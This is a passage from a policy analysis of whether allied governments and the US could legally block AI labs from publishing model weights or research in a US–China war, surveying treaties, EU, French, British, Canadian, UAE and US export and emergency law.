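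A French lab might apply for a patent on a secret training method without knowing that France is already protecting an American application for the same method. The agreement requires France to safeguard the invention's secrecy, and officials could read that as a reason to make the French application secret too, though they would need to use a domestic secrecy order. They would find it much harder to read the agreement as covering a French paper with no patent application behind it.

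The agreement shows that allies have accepted a duty to keep information secret when another government says it must be, though only for a narrow class of documents and with some benefit to their inventors in return. A similar treaty for model weights is conceivable, but governments would have to negotiate it, and the 1960 agreement took four months to enter into force even between the first two countries to ratify it.

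### AUKUS and the Five Eyes

AUKUS, the 2021 partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers AI as well as nuclear-powered submarines. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with the other two from licensing. Congress had required both countries to have export controls comparable to America's first.

To qualify, Australia made it a crime to pass controlled military or dual-use technology to many foreign nationals without a permit, even inside Australia. After universities objected, Parliament made an exception for fundamental research intended for publication. The exception does not apply if disclosure of the results is restricted for reasons connected with Australia's security or a foreign country's. A Sydney laboratory that accepted American money with such restrictions on publication could therefore lose the exception.

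Australia rewrote its law to get easier access to American technology, though no treaty required it to. Washington could make the same kind of offer in AI by sharing its best closed models with countries that agreed to restrict their own labs. Such a deal might exempt university publishing, as Australia's law did when it tightened controls on technology.

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its founding agreement, signed by Britain and America in 1946, covers the exchange of intercepted messages and codebreaking methods. It also restricts what each agency may tell outsiders, even about its own work. This comes very close to requiring a government codebreaker in Britain to keep discoveries secret for an ally's sake, but it places no such duty on a professor at Oxford or an engineer at Cohere.

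The agencies sometimes make their concerns public. In June 2026 the five countries warned that advanced AI could threaten national defence by exploiting software flaws, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In early December 2026, governments had to handle these findings, which none of them wanted an enemy to have. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

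The NSA may have wanted more than that. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research and leave the next steps to the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin* (Lausson, 2026).

In the first official announcement, on 2 December, three American agencies revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in use. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

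Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had found the weaknesses and why the details were secret (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). The prime minister's office endorsed the American assessment the same day (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

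Canada also belongs to the Five Eyes, but its public response was vaguer. In *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security acknowledges that recent AI research could affect some types of cryptography and advises organisations to start replacing older systems, but it gives no details of the discovery.

Other European governments had less information. *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that officials were trying to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information from the United States. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, expected Europeans to keep receiving crucial information late.

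France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued a notice on 4 December that drew on published work. Much of the notice concerned four papers that Anthropic had released that week on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. One paper describes an attack that would need more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, far too many ever to carry out. Outside cryptographers had seen the papers about two weeks before their release. ANSSI called for academic research on the security of post-quantum methods to continue.

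Within one week, Anthropic published an attack with no practical use and withheld another that affected systems people rely on. The company practiced partial closure, choosing what to withhold based on how much harm each attack could do.

The British response supports premise 2 less than it might seem to. Whitehouse was protecting a secret Britain had received, as any agreement on classified information would require. No British lab had made the discovery, so the government never had to decide whether to stop one from publishing. This also happened in peacetime, when Washington had less reason to press its allies.

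It also exposed a dilemma for Washington. Telling an ally the secret obliges that ally to protect it, but also creates another place from which it can leak. An ally that isn't told has no such duty. If Preneel's group in Leuven found the same weakness independently, no agreement on classified information would stop it from publishing. The public announcements may make such a discovery more likely, because mathematicians now know there is something to find.

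### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department also launched Pax Silica, a coalition built around AI, to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing among friendly countries. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the UAE. The European Union joined in June 2026, despite France's initial opposition.

The founding declaration is a political statement without the force of a treaty, and none of its terms restricts publication. The closest term is a promise to protect sensitive technology from undue access by countries of concern. In wartime, a government could argue that releasing open weights breaks that promise, since anyone in China can download them. But the signatories did not commit to that reading, and several were funding open models when they signed.

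News reports in August 2026 described a draft State Department letter on exclusivity. A demand for exclusivity would normally concern which suppliers and partners members deal with. Mistral could comply by buying no Chinese equipment and still publish its weights. If Washington extended the demand to cover who may receive a member's technology, public release would become very hard to defend, because a lab cannot choose who downloads its model. That change would matter more to open-weight developers than anything else connected with Pax Silica.

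### What voters and leaders want

In April 2023 the European Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 16,168 people in eleven EU countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland. On average, 62% wanted their country to stay neutral in a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, and 23% wanted it to support the United States.

The survey is more than three years old and did not cover Britain or Canada. Its question was also about taking sides in a war, a bigger step than asking a company to delay a model. Many people who want neutrality might accept that delay, particularly if they thought it would keep their country out of the fighting. But trust in Washington has since declined. In the same organisation's November 2025 poll, only 16% of respondents in the EU countries covered regarded the United States as an ally that shared their interests and values.

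French president Emmanuel Macron has been the most openly reluctant of the leaders. After visiting Beijing in April 2023, he warned that Europe should not get caught up in crises that were not its own, and soon added that being an ally did not mean being a vassal. In Singapore in May 2025 he sounded more concerned about Taiwan, arguing that letting Russia take Ukrainian land would encourage similar action in Asia. He still wanted Europe and Asia to form a coalition that depended on neither superpower. His term ends in May 2027, so a different president might have to make the decision.

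British ministers have come closer to promising support. In July 2025 a journalist asked John Healey, the defence secretary, about Taiwan, and he replied that Britain and Australia would fight together if they had to. He was speaking in general terms and stressed that Britain wanted a peaceful settlement. British policy remains that people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait should resolve the dispute through dialogue.

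Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, went to Beijing in January 2026 and agreed to lower some trade barriers. In a speech at Davos a few days later, he urged middle powers to act together so that larger ones could not dictate to them. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. But geography ties Canada to the United States more closely than it ties any European ally. The two countries run their air defences through a joint command, NORAD, and a missile aimed at Seattle would also endanger Vancouver.

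None of these leaders has announced what he would do about AI publication in a war. Their statements are at best indirect evidence of that, since they show only how willing each might be to take a political risk for Washington.

### Solidarity without a treaty

Allied governments could still impose secrecy without a treaty duty, because governments often help an ally when no treaty requires it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan imposed sanctions within days, although Ukraine was not their treaty ally. Even Switzerland adopted the EU's measures. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making equipment after American pressure, at some cost to their own companies. If China started a war and the news was full of American sailors' deaths, a French or British minister might find it very hard to defend the release of a model that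 could help the Chinese navy.

Solidarity has also failed. France, Germany and Canada refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, despite heavy American pressure. French physicists declined a 1939 appeal from foreign colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission.

An ally's help seems to depend largely on whether its government shares Washington's view of the war and thinks the sacrifice will achieve something. Allied governments would be more likely to share that view if China had plainly attacked first. It would be hard to convince them that the sacrifice would achieve anything while Chinese labs still published models at least as good as Europe's.

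Washington would also be asking allies to trust it when they were already worried about depending on American AI. Western fears of an American AI "kill switch" had become real by the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). An ally that stopped publishing open weights would depend more on American models, so Washington might have to guarantee access to them for as long as the restrictions lasted.

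Britain is the European ally most likely to agree without such a guarantee, because its agencies work closely with America's. It also has few open-weight developers to restrain, so its agreement would change little. France has much more to withhold and has been warier of following Washington. In a war confined to Asia, it would probably agree to delay releasing a model with unusual hacking ability but refuse a general ban on publishing.

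## What governments could order under their own laws

No treaty obliges France, Britain or Canada to stop its labs from publishing, so a government that wanted to do so would need a power in domestic law or, for France, in EU law. Premise 3 of the argument for closure is that governments have such a power. Most of the powers that come close are export controls, which suit goods and blueprints sent to a known buyer, but an open release has no such buyer.

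### What EU export law covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence to send anything on the regulation's main list, Annex I, outside the EU. The list covers items from nuclear materials to aerospace and describes most of them by their technical properties. Its current version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), includes some chips and computers but has no entry for the weights of a general-purpose AI model.

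A model could still come under the list indirectly, as software or as technology:

- Software is "a collection of one or more 'programs'", and a program is a sequence of instructions. Weights are numbers that a separate program reads, so they fit this definition poorly unless the lab bundles them with code.
- Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use goods. The regulation's examples include models and algorithms, which helps the case for covering weights. But the control reaches only the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item's performance.

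Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concludes that a trained model could count as either, and that many governments are unsure how to apply the rules. Under these tests, a model trained to guide a listed missile would probably need a licence, but Mistral Large 4 probably would not, because it has so many other uses.

Hacking ability is a harder case. The list covers software specially designed to create or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's commands. A lab might need a licence for a model it trained purely to write such attacks, but probably not for a general model that happened to be good at them.

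Listed technology and most listed software are free of control if they are "in the public domain". An item qualifies if it has been made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright terms do not count as restrictions. American export law has a similar exclusion. A model under the Apache 2.0 licence clearly qualifies. Large 4 probably does too, since anyone may redistribute it, but officials could argue that the licence fee for hosting companies is a restriction. *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* (2026), by the French consultancy inno³, warns that a lab's choice of licence and how it publishes can both affect the exemption.

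Technology is also exempt if it is "basic scientific research", meaning work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A proof about why neural networks generalise would qualify, but a paper on getting more training out of each chip probably would not, because its aim is practical. For most AI papers, the stronger protection is that they do not describe how to make or use anything on the list.

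### When a first release counts as an export

Under the regulation, exporting includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU. Uploading a file to a public website fits that description. The public-domain exemption covers material that is already public, which an unreleased model is not. On a strict reading, a lab would need a licence for the first upload of a listed item, but anyone could then share copies without one.

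The Dutch government took the strict reading in 2012. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, and he wanted to publish the work in *Science*. The virus was on the EU list. Officials told him he needed an export licence for the manuscript, and one of them said the exemption for basic research was "not applicable", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Fouchier vowed never to apply for a licence to publish a paper, but he later did, and the government granted it on 27 April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

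His employer went to court over the principle. Judges in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that an appeal court annulled their ruling two years later, but only on procedural grounds. The appeal therefore left open whether a government can require a licence for a first publication.

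In this case, a European government used export law in peacetime to hold up a scientific paper, and a defiant researcher gave in within weeks. But the law applied only because H5N1 was on the export control list. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, Fouchier pointed out that the Haarlem ruling did not apply to H7N9, another bird flu virus, because the list did not mention it then. The list does not mention AI weights now.

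Adding items to Annex I, which applies across the EU, would take months, longer than a short blockade of Taiwan would last. The Commission can amend the annex only in line with international commitments that member states have accepted. Member states told it of some new commitments on 23 May 2025, and the list that included them took effect on 15 November, nearly six months later.

The European Commission (2026) also announced in June that it would evaluate the whole regulation to identify shortcomings. *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, gives 15 October as the deadline for public comments. The evaluation could lead to a proposal on AI models, but it does not itself change any rules.

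The EU's AI Act offers another route, but it is poorly suited to wartime secrecy. The Commission has been able to penalise developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to inno³'s *Open Source and AI*, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are meant to enforce the Act, whose code of practice encourages safeguards before release, as Özcan and colleagues note. They belong to the Commission, so the French government could not use them itself.

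### How one EU member can act alone

Article 4 of the regulation lets a member state control an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item is or may be intended for certain uses. These include weapons of mass destruction and, in a country under an arms embargo, "military end-use", which mainly means building the item into weapons or using it to develop or make them. A letter from the licensing office is enough, and Article 4 contains no exemption for publication.

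Such a letter would be hard to apply to China. Under the regulation, an embargo counts only if the EU's Council, the UN Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe imposed it through a formal decision, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration by European leaders. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) describes a Dutch general licence that excludes embargoed countries, as the regulation defines them, and then excludes China by name, which would be unnecessary if the Dutch thought China met the definition.

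France might do better to cite Russia, which is under a formal EU embargo. If anyone can download a model, Russian arms makers can use it as well as Chinese ones. The French government could therefore cite the threat from Russia as the legal ground for a restriction really meant to keep a model from China.

Article 9 is much broader. A member state may ban the export of an unlisted item, or require a licence for it, "for reasons of public security". It must notify the Commission and the other members without delay and give its precise reasons, but it does not have to wait for their approval. Nineteen of the 27 members had reported measures or powers of this kind by May 2026. France used its power in February 2024 to control quantum computers and equipment for making advanced electronics, but none of the items in its notice is an AI model.

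An Article 9 order against an open release would need careful drafting. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, reports that the exemptions in Annex I also apply to the national lists published that July, unless an entry states otherwise. If a French minister listed large models without excluding the public-domain exemption, a lab that released one openly could argue that the release was exempt. An order could also cover papers by listing the technology for training such models, but officials would then have to decide which of thousands of papers contained it.

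Germany can act without creating a list. Under section 6 of its foreign trade law, the government can restrict a single transaction or action to avert a danger to the country's essential security interests. It could address such an order to Black Forest Labs, a German company that publishes image models.

Once the Commission publishes one EU member's national control list, other members can require a licence for the same items by informing the exporter. Another member can block a French licence only if the item is or will be on that member's territory. If the lab kept its weights on a server in Poland, for example, Poland could object and France would have to refuse the licence. Otherwise, Poland could only ask France to refuse on the ground that the release endangered Poland's essential security. France would have to consult Poland for up to ten working days, but could then grant the licence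 anyway.

### French powers outside export law

France's criminal law may frighten a company more than its export law does. Article 411-6 of the penal code punishes anyone who delivers information or computer data to a foreign power, or makes it accessible to one, if disclosure would harm the nation's fundamental interests, which include its essential scientific and economic potential. The maximum sentence is fifteen years. The article is aimed at spies, and a prosecutor would struggle to use it against a company that had published openly for years, but if the government quoted it in a letter to a company, the company's lawyers would have to take the letter seriously.

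Since a reform in 2023, French ministers meeting in cabinet can also requisition people, companies, goods and services in response to a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. They can do the same if the threat would justify carrying out France's international defence commitments, so France itself need not be under attack. The state must pay compensation. This power is better suited to obtaining goods such as ships and fuel, and it is uncertain whether it would support an order not to publish. The government might instead requisition the computers that hold the weights.

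Patent secrecy is narrower. For up to five months, an inventor who applies for a French patent may not disclose the invention without permission, and the government can extend the ban a year at a time.

In a general war, the government could declare a state of siege, which lets the military ban publications it considers a threat to public order. The country must be in imminent peril from a foreign war or an armed uprising, so a war confined to Asia would not qualify. Parliament must authorise any extension beyond twelve days.

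### Britain

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 is unusually explicit in protecting publication. Under section 8, ministers may not make an order that regulates "the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research" or the making of information generally available to the public, unless the interference is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)".

The minister who makes the order decides whether it is necessary, after considering the circumstances at the time and the need to respect the freedom to publish. Courts could review the decision but would probably defer to it in wartime. An order limited to models above a stated level of hacking ability would be easier to defend than one covering every machine-learning paper. An order could take effect before Parliament debated it.

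British dual-use rules also keep the EU's exemptions for public-domain information and basic research. But in 2022 Britain added China to the countries covered by its own military end-use control, so unlike France, it would not have to argue about whether China is under an embargo.

Two other British laws would probably do little to stop labs from publishing their own work. The Patents Act 1977 lets officials prohibit publication of a patent application that might harm national security, but it does not apply to a lab that posts its work without seeking a patent. The National Security Act 2023 allows life imprisonment for disclosing protected information, but the prosecution must show that the person had a purpose they knew, or should have known, was harmful to Britain. It must also show a link to a foreign power, such as acting on its behalf or intending to benefit it. An engineer who secretly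 sent unreleased weights to a Chinese agency could be guilty, but a company that released its own model to everyone for commercial reasons probably would not be.

British ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if a war threatened serious damage to the country's security and existing powers were inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

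### Canada

Canada's cabinet can add an item to its export control list without a vote in Parliament, as it did with quantum computers and advanced chips in 2024. Under the Export and Import Permits Act, transferring technology includes disclosing its content "in any manner" from Canada to a place abroad. A public upload fits that definition well. Canada's list has the same exemptions for public-domain information and basic research as Europe's, so cabinet would have to write the new entry to override them.

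Cabinet could also add China to its separate list of countries to which any export or technology transfer needs a permit. In recent years the list has contained only North Korea. Adding China would arguably cover every open release, because people in China could download it. It would also require permits for all of Canada's exports to China, which would be a very heavy burden in peacetime but a much lighter one in a war that had already stopped most of the trade.

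The Controlled Goods Program requires companies to register before they handle certain military goods and technology inside Canada. The program does not cover a general-purpose model, but it might cover a version that Cohere adapted for a weapon.

Canada's emergency law is broader than Britain's. Under the Emergencies Act, cabinet can declare a war emergency over an armed conflict "involving Canada or any of its allies" if it is serious enough to be a national emergency that other laws cannot handle. Cabinet may then make almost any order it reasonably believes necessary, apart from conscription. Parliament has to confirm the declaration, which expires after 120 days unless cabinet extends it. Canada could therefore impose secrecy during a US–China war even if it had not joined.

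Canadian courts could still review a decision to use the Emergencies Act. In January 2024 the Federal Court found that the government had acted unreasonably when it used the act against protesters in 2022. A government that wanted to stop one company from releasing one model would have trouble explaining why it needed emergency powers instead of an export order.

### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi could stop TII or MBZUAI from publishing without a special law, because it owns them. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. He could probably stop a release of TII's Falcon models with a phone call, and the public might never learn about the call.

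The UAE also has a law controlling exports of dual-use items, which would matter more for a private start-up. Neither institution is likely to challenge its owner in court. Premise 3 clearly holds in Abu Dhabi, so the outcome there would depend on what the government wanted. Its control of TII would also let it order the institute to keep publishing if it saw an advantage in supplying models that others had withdrawn.

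### Research security

Universities also face research security rules, which governments have tightened in recent years. These rules screen people, partners and projects to keep sensitive research from foreign states, and could easily be mistaken for limits on publication.

| Country | Rule | Who or what it screens | Does it restrict papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Restricted research zones | People who want to enter a protected lab, as visitors, students or staff | Not directly |
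| Canada | Policy on sensitive research and affiliations | Grant applicants with ties to about a hundred named institutions, most of them Chinese | No |
| Britain | Academic Technology Approval Scheme | Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, before they get a visa | No |

In a French restricted zone, the head of a lab needs the ministry's opinion before taking on a doctoral student or an employee, and entering without permission is a crime. Canada's federal research funders have applied their screening policy since May 2024, and its list of sensitive fields includes AI. Britain exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other partners from its screening. In all three countries, a team that passes the screening can normally publish its results openly, where even the institutions it may not work with can read them.

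The rules could still make closure easier, because the offices they create already know which labs do sensitive work and who works there, and could start reading manuscripts. The University of Liège already asks its staff, in a checklist titled *Does your research involve the transfer of dual-use items?*, whether they will publish the research or present it at a conference. SIPRI (2025) sees both opportunities and risks in linking research security to export controls. One risk is that a cautious university would hold back papers the law allows it to publish, because wrongly approving a paper could bring a penalty, while wrongly delaying one usually would not.

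### Academic freedom and wartime derogation

A French or British lab could challenge a ban under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to impart information "regardless of frontiers". Article 10 covers companies as well as individuals, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to academics. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The Charter binds France when it applies EU export law. French law also guarantees university teachers free expression in their research.

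A government may still restrict expression to protect national security if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary in a democratic society. Courts consider whether the restriction goes further than its purpose requires, and they examine orders that block publication in advance especially closely. A three-month ban on releasing one model with dangerous hacking abilities would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, but a ban on publishing all machine-learning papers probably would not survive, since most of them are of no use to an enemy.

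A paper clearly counts as expression, but whether model weights do is unsettled. A court might protect weights less because a file of numbers that runs on a computer is closer to a tool. Governments therefore have more legal room to stop the release of a model's weights than the publication of a paper, even when the paper would help China more.

Under Article 15 of the Convention, a government can suspend some rights, including freedom of expression, in a war or other emergency "threatening the life of the nation". It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must inform the Council of Europe. France used the article after the Paris attacks of November 2015. A war confined to Asia would be unlikely to threaten the life of France or Britain, so neither could easily rely on Article 15. Neither would need it for a narrow ban on publishing, because Article 10 already allows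 restrictions for national security. Article 15 would matter in a general war, if a government wanted to censor whole fields of research.

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects expression but allows reasonable limits. Parliament can override that protection for five years at a time, even in peacetime, by saying so in a statute.

### A Paris lab with a week to go

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan and France is not at war. On a Monday, a Paris lab announces that it will post the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model the following Monday. The French government wants to stop the release. The lab has not applied for a patent, and it built the model without classified information. The table lists the government's main options from fastest to slowest, with estimated timings.

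| Instrument | Earliest effect | What the government needs | The lab's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a minister | Same day | Goodwill, or contracts it can offer or withhold | It is free to refuse |
| Warning under Article 411-6 | Same day | A credible claim that release would harm fundamental interests | Publishing a product is not spying |
| Export letter under Article 4 | One to three days | Signs that the model may go into weapons in an embargoed country | China is not formally embargoed, and the link to weapons is speculative |
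| Order under Article 9 | About a week | Public-security reasons, a published order and notice to Brussels | The ban is disproportionate |
| Requisition decree | About a week | A serious threat, a cabinet decision and compensation | The power does not extend to silencing a company |
| New statute | Weeks or months | A majority in Parliament | The statute violates the constitution |

The government would probably start with a phone call. If that failed, it could send the export letter to gain time while officials drafted an Article 9 order. France signed its order on quantum computers on 2 February 2024 and published it on 10 February. Officials in a hurry could work faster, but a week would leave little room for mistakes. A preview as long as Mistral's for Large 4 would give them three weeks.

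The lab could go to an administrative court at once. Under one urgent procedure, a judge has 48 hours to rule on a serious and plainly illegal violation of a fundamental freedom. Under another, a judge can suspend a decision if the matter is urgent and its legality is in serious doubt. The lab's strongest argument would be that anyone can already download a better Chinese model, so the ban would hurt the lab without protecting anyone. The government would answer that a judge can lift the ban later but cannot undo a release. The government would probably win if the ban lasted only a few weeks. Its case would be weaker if the ban had no end date or if it could not say what the model added to those already available.

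The lab might try to avoid the ban by moving the file to a subsidiary in another EU country. The EU regulation lets members require licences for some transfers within the bloc, but France has not done so, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. However, the regulation treats whoever decides to make software available abroad as the exporter, so the lab would still need a French licence if managers in Paris made that decision.

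If the weights were already online, most of these powers would come too late. The government could order the lab to take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded. The weights would also meet the EU's definition of public-domain material, so the exemption would protect most people who passed them on.

Human rights law would also make a continuing ban harder to defend. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated Article 10 by continuing to stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, after it had come out in the United States. The court reasoned that the information was no longer secret. A French lab could make the same argument about weights that thousands of people had copied.

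The government could still prosecute the lab if it had broken an order, and could stop it from releasing whatever remained private, such as the training code, an improved version or the next model. It would have less control over the lab's engineers, who could go on helping foreign users run the model because France has not extended its licensing of technical assistance to unlisted items. If a lab posted its weights without any announcement, the government would have only these options.

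## How far US export law reaches models made abroad

If a European government declined to stop a release, the US government might try to stop it directly. Premise 4 of the argument for closure is that the US could do this through its own law or other leverage. The most important law is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR and sometimes applies them to goods that a foreign company made in its own country.

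### When the EAR apply to a foreign model

An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS claims authority over it. The exporter may still not need a licence, which depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, an AI model could become subject to the EAR in four ways:

- It is in the United States, whoever made it.
- It is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- A foreign company made it, but controlled US software or technology accounts for more than 25% of its value (10% for destinations such as Iran and North Korea).
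- A foreign company made it with specified US technology, or with equipment that itself derives from such technology. This is the foreign direct product rule.

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) probably apply to Mistral's copies of Large 4 in Europe only if the foreign direct product rule covers them. The copies are neither in the United States nor of US origin. Any American open-source software that Mistral used probably adds nothing to their share of US content, because the EAR do not cover most published software. The Nvidia chips that Mistral used to make the model add nothing either, because no part of them is in the finished file.

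A copy of a Mistral model on an American server would be subject to the EAR because of its location, and Mistral offers customers processing in the United States. Before the model was published, BIS could have required a licence to send that copy abroad, but Mistral would still have had its own copies in Europe.

BIS enforces the foreign direct product rule against European companies. In June 2026 it fined Bosch about $36 million over sensors and car software that two subsidiaries had made in Germany. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the subsidiaries' plants relied on chip-making machines and microcontrollers derived from US technology. Bosch knew the products were going to the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates, so it needed US licences to sell them.

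The rule applied to Bosch might also cover a private sale of a European model. If Mistral sold unreleased weights to Huawei, BIS could argue that the Nvidia chips used to train them were a "major component" of the plant that produced them. But the rule applies only when the exporter knows that a Chinese company on a US list is involved, so it is much harder to apply to weights that Mistral posts for anyone to download.

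### The publication exclusion

Most technology and software is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers without a licence, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted.

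A second exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose this exclusion if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national-security reasons, and regain it when those limits end. If a Canadian team working in California accepted Pentagon funding that let officials block its papers, the unpublished results could become subject to the EAR. The risk would be small if the same team worked in Toronto without that condition.

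eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* shows that BIS has already made two exceptions to the publication exclusion. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication unless its source code is public and meets certain conditions. Files posted online also stay controlled if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly to make a gun. The gun exception is the closer precedent for model weights because it treats a file as a tool that a machine can run. BIS could write a similar exception for weights without restricting research papers.

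### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put model weights on the US control list for the first time. The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the closed weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations.

A new foreign direct product rule extended this control to models trained abroad on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. BIS claimed authority over most advanced chips because their makers rely on US technology, even when the factory is in Taiwan. A model that a French company trained on these chips would have fallen under American law even if the company had built its own data centre and hired only French engineers.

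BIS made an exception that let developers send the weights without a licence to companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories, including France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, if the recipient met security requirements. The exception did not cover Switzerland or the Gulf states, and BIS would normally have refused a licence to send such weights there.

The rule also excluded published weights. BIS knew of no open model that had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, since small companies could build products on them and independent researchers could study their safety. The exclusion also covered published models with further training, for which the allowance was at least 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> additional operations. Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt too, because nobody would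 have reason to steal them.

This gave developers an odd incentive to publish their weights. Suppose a French lab had trained a model that was above the threshold and better than any open one. Delivering the weights privately to a Swiss bank would have required an American licence, which the lab was unlikely to get. But the lab could have posted them online without a licence, and the bank could have downloaded them along with everyone else.

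Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect.

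BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal removed model weights from the control list but kept the worldwide rule on chips. Chips in a French data centre can therefore still be subject to the EAR, which gives Washington bargaining power, but the list no longer has an entry for models trained on them.

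### Which models the 2025 threshold would have caught

Developers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

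For Mistral Large 4, *N* is 52 billion. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Mistral would have needed:

*D* = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 52 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>

That is 320 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use. The hardware gives a separate estimate. Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Multiplying these figures gives about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could double the total, which would still be less than half the threshold.

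The table applies the same methods to other cases. The estimate for Apertus assumes 15 trillion tokens, and the last two rows assume chips as efficient as Mistral's.

| Model or computing cluster | Estimated operations | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20% |
| 50-megawatt cluster, two months | 10<sup>26</sup> | 100% |
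| One-gigawatt cluster, two months | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 20 times |

The 2025 rule would therefore have missed both Apertus and Large 4 even if their developers had kept them closed. It targeted models from the largest American labs and from any foreign lab that caught up with them. But Mistral hopes to have a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, which would let it pass the rule's compute threshold in about three days. A Gulf state with a very large data centre could pass it sooner. A compute threshold is also a poor measure of danger, since a small model trained specifically for hacking could stay far below it.

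### What a wartime government would have to change

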